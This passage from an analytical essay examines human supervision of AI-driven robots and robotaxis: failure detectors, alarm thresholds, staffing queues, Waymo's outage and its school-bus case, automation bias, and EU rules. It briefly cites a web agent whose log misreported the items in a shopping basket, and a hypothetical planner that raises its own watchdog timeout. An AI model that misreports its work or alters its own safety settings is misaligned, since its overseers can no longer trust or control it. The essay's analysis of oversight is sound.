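If each switch takes ten time steps, the burden comes to about 258 steps for ThriftyDAgger and about 455 for SafeDAgger. The robots finished fewer tasks under HG-DAgger, which had people watch them constantly, than under ThriftyDAgger. This is weak evidence because the study had only ten people and one simulated task, but it fits the common-sense view that nobody can watch three robots properly at once.

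### Detecting failure inside a VLA

Since 2025, researchers have built failure detectors for VLAs. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed at 80–90% of tasks they have trained on, but only 30–60% of unfamiliar ones. The SAFE detector reads the VLA's internal activations, the numbers it computes while turning images into movements. When runs fail, these numbers tend to drift into the same region, even across quite different tasks. A small network learns to recognise that region from successful and failed runs, and converts the activations into a failure score. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

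In simulations of unfamiliar tasks, the better version of SAFE gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one about 78% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

SAFE also sets its threshold by conformal prediction, but calibrates it only on successful runs. This limits how often the detector raises an alarm during a run that would have succeeded, but not how many failures it misses, so a detector that never raised an alarm would meet the limit. *FailureSpot* (2026), which scores each moment of a run, sets its threshold in the same way. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either finds a problem. That should catch more failures, but if each detector has a 5% false alarm rate, the pair could have a rate of up to 10%. *VLA-Scope* (2026) predicts whether a run will fail partly from how the scene and the instruction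 differ from the training data.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, try to limit both kinds of error. Their detector, VLA-TuG, trains only on the part of a failed run before the failure, because the later part shows what failure looks like when it is too late to prevent it. The designer chooses a maximum false alarm rate α and a minimum share β of failures to catch in time. If the calibration data can't support both, the method returns no threshold, so the designer learns before deployment that the alarm isn't good enough. The method returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 test runs, depending on the targets.

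Whenever VLA-TuG returned a threshold, it met both targets on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false alarm target in 40–86% of runs and the early detection target in 57–90%. An older method of setting thresholds met its false alarm target in at most 21% of runs. These percentages are rough because there were only 14 runs.

The detector is weaker than the guarantees might suggest. On a real robot doing unfamiliar tasks, VLA-TuG caught about 26% of failures in time, averaged over false alarm rates from zero to 40%, and SAFE caught 25%. The exact figures may be off because a language model labelled when the failures began, but a supervisor who waited for either alarm would miss most failures of this kind.

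### What a threshold costs in staff

With a given planner and detector, a company can choose either the error rate or the number of calls for help, and that choice determines the other. KnowNo lets the company choose the error rate, while ThriftyDAgger lets it choose the number of calls.

Podolinsky and colleagues give a formula for the share of alarms that are real:

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

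where π is the share of runs that fail. Suppose 5% of the warehouse's 8,000 fetches a day would fail, and each alarm takes a supervisor 30 seconds. The detection rates below are assumptions.

| False alarm rate | Failures caught | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Staff time | Failures missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 60% | 1,380 | 17% | 11.5 hours | 160 |
| 5% | 40% | 540 | 30% | 4.5 hours | 240 |
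| 1% | 15% | 136 | 44% | 1.1 hours | 340 |

A better planner won't save the supervisors much time until the company resets the threshold or improves the detector. Even if only 1% of fetches failed, the setting in the first row would still produce 1,236 alarms a day, because 96% of them would be false alarms from successful runs.

Managers who are short of staff will be tempted to raise the threshold at which a robot asks for help. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget for help could vary with the time of day and be lower at night, when fewer people are available. But a robot that does the same work at night will run into the same trouble and get less help. Gao and colleagues warn that withholding necessary help can undermine safety even if it reduces cost. When few supervisors are available, it would be safer to give the robots fewer or easier jobs than to raise the threshold.

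### How many robots one supervisor can serve

Researchers in human-robot interaction estimate this number with a formula called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. The number of machines one person can serve is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, plus one for the machine the person is helping. If a warehouse robot works for ten minutes between calls and each call takes 30 seconds, one supervisor can serve 600/30 + 1 = 21 robots.

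That figure assumes that the robots' calls never overlap. Real calls arrive at random, so some robots wait while the supervisor helps another. Under standard queueing assumptions, 21 such robots would wait an average of about 95 seconds for each answer, three times as long as the answer takes. With ten robots, the wait would be about 19 seconds. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit, and a sensible number of robots is well below it.

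The ThriftyDAgger study shows the same gap. Its robots worked for about 100 time steps between calls, and each call took about 23 steps, which gives a fan-out of 5.4. But with only three robots, participants spent half their time helping, and each robot was idle for 7% of the session.

### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo's 70 agents and 3,000 cars allow a similar estimate for robotaxis. The 70 include the team that responds to collisions, so fewer are available for ordinary calls. The call rates and the 30-second call length below are assumptions, because no company told the Office of Senator Markey how often its staff intervene.

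If each car calls once an hour, the fleet makes 3,000 calls an hour, which keep 25 agents busy. At ten calls per car per hour, the fleet would need 250 agents. Seventy agents can answer at most 8,400 calls an hour, or 2.8 per car.

Human Progress, a website that champions technological progress, treats the ratio of agents to cars as proof that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of situations on their own. The ratio supports this claim for an average hour, since 70 agents can give 3,000 cars at most 84 seconds of attention each, but it doesn't show what happens when many cars need help at once.

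Above the limit, the queue grows but eventually stops, because waiting cars aren't driving and so don't run into new problems and call again. Suppose each car calls ten times per hour of driving. The queue grows until only 840 cars are still driving, since together they make the 8,400 calls an hour that the agents can answer. Another 70 cars are getting help, and the other 2,090 are waiting.

| Calls per car per hour of driving | Agents needed | Cars driving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
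| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 | Nearly all | Almost none | Almost none |
| 5 | 125 | 1,680 | 1,250 | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 250 | 840 | 2,090 | 15 minutes |
| 30 | 750 | 280 | 2,650 | 19 minutes |

Even if all 3,000 cars called at the same moment, none would wait more than about 21 minutes, as long as each call still took 30 seconds. That is still too long if the cars are waiting in traffic lanes. The table's figures are also based on every car being on the road with the same problem, which overstates the demand in a local emergency. But if 1,000 cars in one city called ten times an hour and the other 2,000 called once an hour, the company would still need 100 agents.

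### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent first. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

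This time, cars all over the affected area came to dark traffic signals at once. Waymo says its cars got through more than 7,000 of them, but the requests for confirmation created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. As the outage went on, the company paused its service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

The account explains the cause openly but omits the number of requests and how long the cars waited. At a conference held by the state regulator in January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis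 during Dec. power outage*. San Francisco's filing to the regulator mentions three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers trying to clear the streets called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. This held up calls in which dispatchers could have told Waymo which cars were blocking a fire engine.

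Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right about the queue. Each request was reasonable by itself, and the cars were following a rule that had worked before. But the designers had also chosen what a car does while it waits, and because of that choice, cars waiting for a slow answer blocked the street.

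A statistical guarantee like KnowNo's would not have prevented the backlog. It limits how often the machine acts wrongly, and a machine can stay within that limit while requesting help at every dark signal. The same problem could occur on a smaller scale in a warehouse if a supplier changed its labels overnight and all 40 robots requested help with them in the same hour.

### Coping with many calls at once

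The first remedy is to improve what the machine does by default when nobody answers. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for years for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* distinguishes a car that simply pauses while it waits for help from one that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. A car that pulled over where it could before asking for help would still delay its passenger, but it would be less likely to hold up the traffic behind it.

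A default can also make the call unnecessary. After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power failures so that they could pass dark signals more decisively. This is better than just raising the threshold for asking, which would let a car proceed with the same uncertainty. In KnowNo's terms, the information about the outage lets the car rule out some of the options it was uncertain about.

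A supervisor could also answer a question once for the whole fleet instead of repeating the answer for each car. For example, they could rule that cars should treat every dark traffic light in a district as a four-way stop until midnight. If the answer was wrong, though, every car would make the same mistake, so a second person should check it, and it should expire.

Priority rules change the order of the queue without shortening it. With 70 agents and 30-second calls, an agent becomes free every 0.43 seconds on average, so an urgent call moved to the front would be answered almost at once instead of after 15 minutes, provided that few calls were urgent. A car blocking a live lane or a railway crossing should go ahead of one parked at the kerb. But a car may not have detected a fire engine behind it, so reports from dispatchers also need priority and separate staff to take them.

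The type of failure might help to decide which robot gets help first. VLA-TuG sorts failures into ten types and can list the three most likely, so that the system can respond to the most dangerous of them. But on a real robot doing unfamiliar tasks, its top prediction was only 8% more accurate than always naming the most common type. For now, an order based on each machine's location and speed would be more dependable.

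Reserve staff add capacity, but they have to arrive quickly. In the example with ten calls per hour of driving, about 1,200 cars would be waiting after five minutes and 1,900 after fifteen, so if reserve staff took fifteen minutes to log in, the queue would already be almost at its full length. Keeping 180 extra agents at their desks for a few bad days a year would be expensive. It might be more practical to train other employees to answer the simplest calls and to have them practise regularly.

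The remaining option is to limit the fleet. At ten calls an hour, 70 agents can keep about 840 cars moving, or 12 per agent instead of 43. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but has since loosened the rule. A fixed ratio is easy to enforce, but it doesn't account for how often the cars call or what they do while they wait. A company whose cars pull over safely would need as many operators per car as one whose cars stop in the road.

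Koopman and Missy Cummings, another specialist in automated vehicle safety, want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, to ensure that the operator can handle large-scale failures, according to the Reuters story *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). Koopman pointed out that an earthquake would have been worse than the outage. Traffic jams on 4 July 2026 added to public concern about San Francisco's driverless cars, according to DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026).

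A regulator could test for this before allowing a larger fleet. The company would simulate a citywide outage with a realistic number of agents, and measure how long cars stayed in traffic lanes and how long the fire department waited on the phone. It should then repeat the test with no agents, because an earthquake could cut the mobile network too.

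## Why an attentive supervisor still gives the wrong answer

Even when a company has enough staff to answer every call quickly, some of the answers will be wrong. One unusually well-documented case began at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, when a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the hinged signs that tell other drivers to wait.

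According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, as did a car behind it, and there was no crash.

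### What the investigators have left open

The NTSB has established the question, the answer and the order of events, but not the probable cause. Its account doesn't include the picture the agent saw, how long the agent looked at it, or the car's estimate of how likely it was that the signals were on.

It doesn't mention latency either. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information, but offered no evidence that it had. An ordinary delay seems unlikely to explain the error, because Waymo's domestic latency is 150 milliseconds one way and the car had already stopped for the bus before it sent the agent its question. The picture would probably have had to be several seconds old to show the bus without its signals. Camera systems sometimes fall that far behind, so the investigators still need to check.

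Other explanations are possible. The three cars in the next lane drove between the Waymo car and the bus, so one of them may have blocked the view. A strobing light can also look dark in a single frame. Or the agent may have seen other drivers keep going and assumed this was allowed. These are guesses, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, warns against drawing conclusions before the investigators do. He expected their final report to take 12 to 24 months.

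The case weakens the companies' assurance that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. The car had already stopped automatically, but it accepted a single word that contradicted its reason for stopping.

### The federal recall query

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses in Austin for months by then, and the company had blamed its software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that a release from August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour. The software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and make it drive on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and its report doesn't mention remote assistance.

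Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that this explanation doesn't match the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. The violations also continued after the update. By late January 2026, Austin's school district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's had documented nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

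In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said its fix was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It isn't a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

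Waymo also claims to do better around school buses than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the company pointed to the more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers that Austin had recorded. Koopman estimates from a back-of-the-envelope calculation that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. A proper comparison needs the number of times each group met a stopped bus, and Waymo has said only that its cars meet thousands a week.

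NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The published figures also don't separate cars that drove on by themselves from cars that followed an agent's answer. So the January case shows that a wrong answer can send a car past a school bus, but it doesn't show that wrong answers explain the wider pattern.

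### The work that automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the supervisor's difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to do the rest and watch the automatic system. Operators lose their skills because they rarely practise them, but they have to take over when something unusual has happened and the work is harder than normal.

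Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person monitoring it is badly placed to judge whether a particular decision is right.

Both points apply to learned planners. A robotaxi handles the easy junctions itself and refers only the doubtful ones to remote staff. A warehouse supervisor might go for months without steering a robot and then have to drive one out from under a collapsed rack. Controlling a machine remotely is hard even for people who do it regularly. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car intervened because of the remote driver's performance. That number is hard to interpret without the distance driven. A driverless service, however, has nobody in the car to make such corrections.

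### Watching for something that rarely happens

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth tested how long people can keep watch. Participants watched a pointer move round a dial in small jumps, one a second, for two hours. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. After that, the miss rate hardly changed.

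Mackworth's volunteers were trying to do well, and the double jumps were easy to see. A supervisor with a veto over a reliable robot has a similar task, but with rarer and less clear signals. If the supervisor misses a hazard, nobody tells the warehouse robot to stop, so its stopping distance of 2.15 metres no longer applies. Changing supervisors every half-hour should avoid much of the decline, but the volunteers missed one signal in six even when they were fresh.

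The Austin agent was responding to a question, so falling vigilance doesn't explain the answer well. Having the machine send questions spares the supervisor long periods of watching but exposes them to other kinds of error.

### Agreeing with the machine

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when what they can see should lead them to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast X-rays, each shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

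*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Across 392 trials, participants chose to verify the AI's work in 59%, rejected its help in 29%, and handed the task over completely in only 12%. Even when they rated their trust in the system highly, they kept some control 79% of the time. But people who choose to check the AI's work can still miss its errors, as the radiologists did.

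People sometimes keep deferring to an AI after it has been wrong. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a large behavioural study by Naito and Shirado in which people who treated an AI as an authority on the future gave up guaranteed rewards, and kept doing so even when its predictions failed.

A supervisor is most likely to defer to the planner when it proposes an action for approval, as Motional's cars do. Waymo's prompt in Austin was a neutral question, so the agent had no suggestion to agree with. Instead, the software seems to have given the agent's answer too much weight.

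### Joining a scene halfway through

Unlike a driver who stops at a junction, a remote agent usually hasn't seen the road leading up to it. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) explains that this is because the agent connects only after a notification arrives.

Lu, Coster and de Winter measured how long this assessment takes in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes on a monitor for between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. Placement improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

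An agent who answers after five seconds may know roughly where everything is but not how it is moving. That may be enough to tell whether a road is closed, but not whether a gap in traffic is safe. Managers who judge agents by speed will get answers based on less information. The machine can send the last ten seconds of video with its request, so that the agent sees how the situation came about.

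A camera's narrow view makes the assessment even harder. In *"Where Am I?" Acquiring Situation Awareness Using a Remote Robot Platform* (2004), Yanco and Drury found that people operating a rescue robot spent about 30% of their time just working out where the robot was and what was around it.

Suppose the warehouse robot's forward camera covers 60 degrees. One metre ahead, it shows a strip of floor only 1.15 metres wide. A person just outside that strip is 0.58 metres from the robot's centre line. Moving at 1.6 m/s, they can reach the centre line in under 0.4 seconds, long before the supervisor could respond. More cameras would widen the view but give the supervisor more pictures to search.

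### People reviewing plans that a model wrote

Most of these experiments are older than learned planners. Two from 2026 come closer to a supervisor who has to approve a model's plan.

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes software that turns a robot's map of a room into a simulation and runs the plan there before the robot moves. In a user study, people predicted whether plans would succeed after seeing a photograph of the scene and either a video of the map as a cloud of points or a video of the simulated plan. The simulation improved their predictions by up to 18% for plans that failed because a step couldn't be carried out, such as one that told a one-armed robot to pick up all the blocks before putting any down. The simulation can display an error message in these cases, so some improvement was to be expected.

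However, the simulation contains only what is in the robot's map. If the map labels a bottle of bleach as water, the simulation will show the supervisor a robot successfully pouring a glass of water. The cheaper of the system's two methods for finding 3D models made a similar mistake when it represented a van as a pickup truck. When the map is wrong, the photograph is the supervisor's only independent evidence, so it needs to stay on the screen.

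The second experiment involved a web-browsing AI agent rather than a robot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. They and the agent still got 16 of 31 attempts wrong. One participant tried to order a pizza with two side dishes and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the browser showed only two.

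The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the most errors with a summary that set out what the task required, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to mean much in a group of 12. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A robot's supervisor may react the same way to a tidy list of steps, so designers need to test a clear display with plans that contain errors, not just ask users whether they like it.

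Other work on approval leaves out the person's judgement. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested a gate that requires human approval for risky robot actions, and the gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked it. But the paper states that software generated the approvals at random, so the test did not measure how well a person would judge the requests.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a planner's commands is wrong and a person reviews every command. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 1 command in 5,000 is still wrong after review. In the warehouse, with 8,000 fetches a day, review reduces the number of wrong fetches from 8 a day to 1.6.

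The calculation depends on the reviewer failing independently of the planner. If a supplier has put the wrong label on a bin, the planner reads it and chooses that bin. The reviewer reads the same label in the same image and approves. Let s be the share of the planner's errors in which the image also misleads the reviewer, c the share of the other errors that the reviewer catches, and p the planner's error rate. The rate of errors that get through is

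p × [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)]

The table uses the same error rate of 1 in 1,000 and catch rate of 80%. In this example, a second reviewer looks at the same image and catches 80% of what the first missed, apart from the shared errors.

| Planner errors in which the image also misleads the reviewer | Wrong commands that pass one reviewer | Wrong fetches a day, one reviewer | Wrong fetches a day, two reviewers |
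| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 1 in 2,500 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,667 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 8 |

If half of the errors are shared, a second reviewer prevents less than one wrong fetch a day. A barcode scanner or a scale that weighs the bin would probably prevent more, because neither relies on the image.

The 80% may also be too high. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is ten times lower than 1%, so a catch rate measured in a test full of errors is a poor guide to an ordinary shift. A planner that makes fewer errors makes each remaining one harder for the reviewer to catch.

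False alarms also teach reviewers to approve commands. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of good commands, they will reject about 80 good fetches a day and 6 bad ones. More than nine out of ten rejections will turn out to be unnecessary.

The person approving an action may also want the job done. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, an agent that asks its user for permission blurs the line between user and overseer. A warehouse manager who needs the bins by noon has a reason to press "approve" that a separate supervisor wouldn't have.

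### Asking a better question

Waymo's prompt in Austin combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was an ordinary bus, that its lights were off, or that the agent couldn't see any lights. Only the first two would be reasons to drive on.

A better request would contain two separate questions, whether the red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out, and would allow "can't tell" as an answer. It would include several seconds of video, since a single frame can miss a flashing light, along with a close-up of the side of the bus and a note of how old the footage is. The car could wait to treat the road as clear until the agent had answered both questions. This takes longer than a one-word reply, so it makes sense only where a mistake could hurt someone.

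Designers also have to decide whether to show the machine's assessment before the agent answers. The mammography results suggest showing it afterwards. But if the screen shows that the car has stopped because it may have detected a stop arm, an agent who defers to the machine will keep the car stopped, which is the safer mistake. It therefore seems reasonable to show warnings before the agent answers and proposals to move only afterwards.

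### Staying put when nobody is sure

With a cautious default, the machine doesn't move if the supervisor's answer is missing, unclear or "can't tell". This works particularly well when a car has stopped for a school bus, because the bus will soon turn off its signals and drive away. The car can detect this and go without an answer, after a short wait.

Other obstacles don't go away by themselves. A car that stops for a picture of a stop sign on a parked van could stay there all day. If many cars meet the same problem at once, waiting by default also adds to the queue described in the previous section. Each type of question therefore needs its own default, including a time after which the car should look for another route or somewhere to park.

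### Treating the answer as evidence

Instead of obeying an answer, the machine can combine it with what its sensors indicate. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

odds after the answer = odds before × P("No" if signals are active) / P("No" if they aren't)

Suppose the car's sensors indicate a 90% chance that the signals are on, or odds of 9 to 1, and that agents answer this question correctly 98% of the time. A "No" multiplies those odds by 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. That leaves a 16% chance that the signals are on, so the car should stay where it is.

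How sure the car must be that a school bus isn't active before passing it depends on how bad each mistake would be. If passing an active school bus is 1,000 times worse than waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is active is below about 0.1%. One "No" from the supervisor would bring the chance that low only if the car's own estimate was already below about 5%. If the car's estimate started at 90%, even two independent "No" answers would leave a chance of 0.4%, which is still too high.

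These numbers are invented, and nobody has published what Waymo's car had computed before it contacted the agent. Real calculations are harder because the agent looks at images from the car's own cameras. If those images mislead both the car and the agent, the agent's answer adds less evidence than the formula assumes.

The drawback of this approach is that a car will also resist a correct answer when its sensors give a wrong reading with high confidence, and correcting such errors is one reason for having remote staff. The agent then needs a way to supply stronger evidence, such as a report from a police officer at the scene. An instruction to stop or wait needs no such evidence, so the machine should accept it at once.

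### A second person for permission to move

The same asymmetry limits how many extra agents a second review requires. An answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus needs confirmation, but one that keeps the car waiting does not. The earlier estimate for Waymo's fleet was 25 busy agents, assuming one call per car per hour. If half of the answers permitted motion and a second person reviewed each of those, the company would need about 38. It would need far fewer extra agents if only questions about school buses, railway crossings and people in the road required a second answer.

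The second reviewer shouldn't see the first answer, and should have a different camera view if one exists. Otherwise the company pays two people for little more than one opinion, as the table of errors shows. If the reviewers disagree, the machine should wait.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

All these calculations need a figure for how often supervisors are right, and ordinary records don't provide it. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that a log of approvals and rejections doesn't show whether supervisors reviewed carefully or rubber-stamped. Companies can't rely on complaints either. According to Koopman, most reports of Waymo's violations came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras.

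Airports have long addressed this problem with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener finds them. A warehouse could do the same with wrong plans. If 1 in 100 approval requests were a test, supervisors would see 80 tests a day, which would take about 13 minutes in total at ten seconds each. The robot must not carry out a planted plan even if the supervisor approves it. For vehicles, it would be safer to test agents with recorded scenes that aren't connected to a car.

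A supervisor who catches 16 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate from 58% to 92%. If the supervisor catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. A company should therefore collect results over several weeks before judging anyone. It should first look for kinds of error that everybody misses, since those probably call for a better display or another sensor.

The tests also make errors less rare, which should help people stay alert, although Wolfe's volunteers still missed 30% of the tools when 1 picture in 100 contained one. The planted cases have to include difficult ones, such as a mislabelled bin or a school bus half hidden behind a car. If they are all obvious, the company will measure a high catch rate and learn nothing about the errors that the planner and the supervisor both make.

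## What laws and standards require of remote supervision

Companies that plant errors to test their supervisors do so voluntarily. Several laws cover remote supervision, and legislators are preparing more. Most require that a person be able to intervene, but let the manufacturer decide how quickly the intervention must work and how many machines that person may supervise.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

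The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much.

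Under Article 26, companies that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep logs for at least six months.

Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly the stop has to work or include a test of whether a supervisor notices errors. It sets a number of staff only for systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but no such rule covers restarting a robot next to a person.

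These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus also stopped Article 14 from applying directly to machinery. The AI Act divides product laws into two groups. Its requirements apply directly to products in the first group, which includes medical device law, so a surgical robot with a learned planner will probably have to meet Article 14 itself. Most of the Act doesn't apply to products in the second group, which already included car law and now includes machinery law. For machinery, the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

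The requirements to be matched include Article 14 but not Article 26. A warehouse company could therefore receive a robot built for good oversight but have no duty under the AI rules to train its supervisor or give them authority to stop it. Employers have general duties to train staff who use machines, but those duties don't cover supervising a machine from another city.

A learned planner may also fall outside the high-risk class. AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product law requires third-party assessment. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for automation, convenience or performance, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. If a manufacturer puts a certified action gate between the planner and the motors, it can argue that a planner failure no longer endangers anyone. This argument is reasonable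 for collisions, but it fails for a robot that slowly and gently hands somebody a knife blade first. A human check would be most useful in such cases.

### The Machinery Regulation's remote supervisor

Regulation 2023/1230 mainly binds manufacturers and applies from 20 January 2027. It contains the most specific European rules on remote supervision. Annex III covers autonomous mobile machinery, such as the warehouse robot, and describes a "supervisory function" through which a person monitors the machine from a distance, though not necessarily all the time. Its main requirements are:

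- The function lets the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and nothing else.
- It allows these actions only while the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or on a screen, and while the protective devices are working.
- It gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and alerts them to dangerous situations that need their intervention.
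- The machine can't operate while the function is inactive.
- The machine performs its safety functions by itself, even when the orders come from a remote supervisor.

Many of these requirements agree with the engineering. The last one keeps the interlocks on the robot, where network delay can't weaken them. The rule about an inactive function resembles a watchdog on the supervisor's link. A single forward camera would hardly give a complete view.

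However, the regulation doesn't limit how old the picture may be. The agricultural robot's slow camera could show a complete but outdated view of the scene. The regulation also doesn't specify how long the link may be silent before the function counts as inactive, although that time affects how far the machine travels before it stops. It sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor.

The condition that the supervisor must see the area is also badly placed. Read literally, it applies to stopping the machine as well as starting it, so a camera failure would disable the remote stop when the supervisor has most reason to use it. A sensible manufacturer would make the machine stop automatically if the video fails, which satisfies both the wording and the purpose of the condition.

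The duty to alert the supervisor will be hard to meet with learned failure detectors like VLA-TuG, which missed most failures on unfamiliar tasks. Not every failure is dangerous, but a manufacturer would need much better evidence before relying on such a detector.

### Corruption, settings and records

Under the same annex, neither connecting a remote device nor a fault in a wireless link may create a hazard. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software or data. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by outsiders.

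The regulation requires this result but doesn't prescribe signatures, counters or time limits. A manufacturer could authenticate every command but overlook the late "resume" and still believe it had complied. The regulation also doesn't treat a misleading notice on a shelf as corruption, because nobody has altered any software or data.

Another provision, more relevant to that problem, prohibits a control system with "self-evolving behaviour" from making the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A signed permission for one task in aisles 3 to 5 would be a good way to comply. It isn't clear whether the provision covers a model that learned during training but no longer changes once the robot is in use.

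The annex also bars the machine and its operators from changing safety settings if doing so could create a hazard. This rule plainly covers a planner that raises its own robot's watchdog timeout.

The regulation requires records of interventions and of safety software versions to remain available for five years, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. It doesn't make clear whether the decision data include camera images. If every image had to be kept, a robot that worked one eight-hour shift a day would need about 5.3 terabytes of storage at the rate estimated earlier, which gives manufacturers a reason to exclude images.

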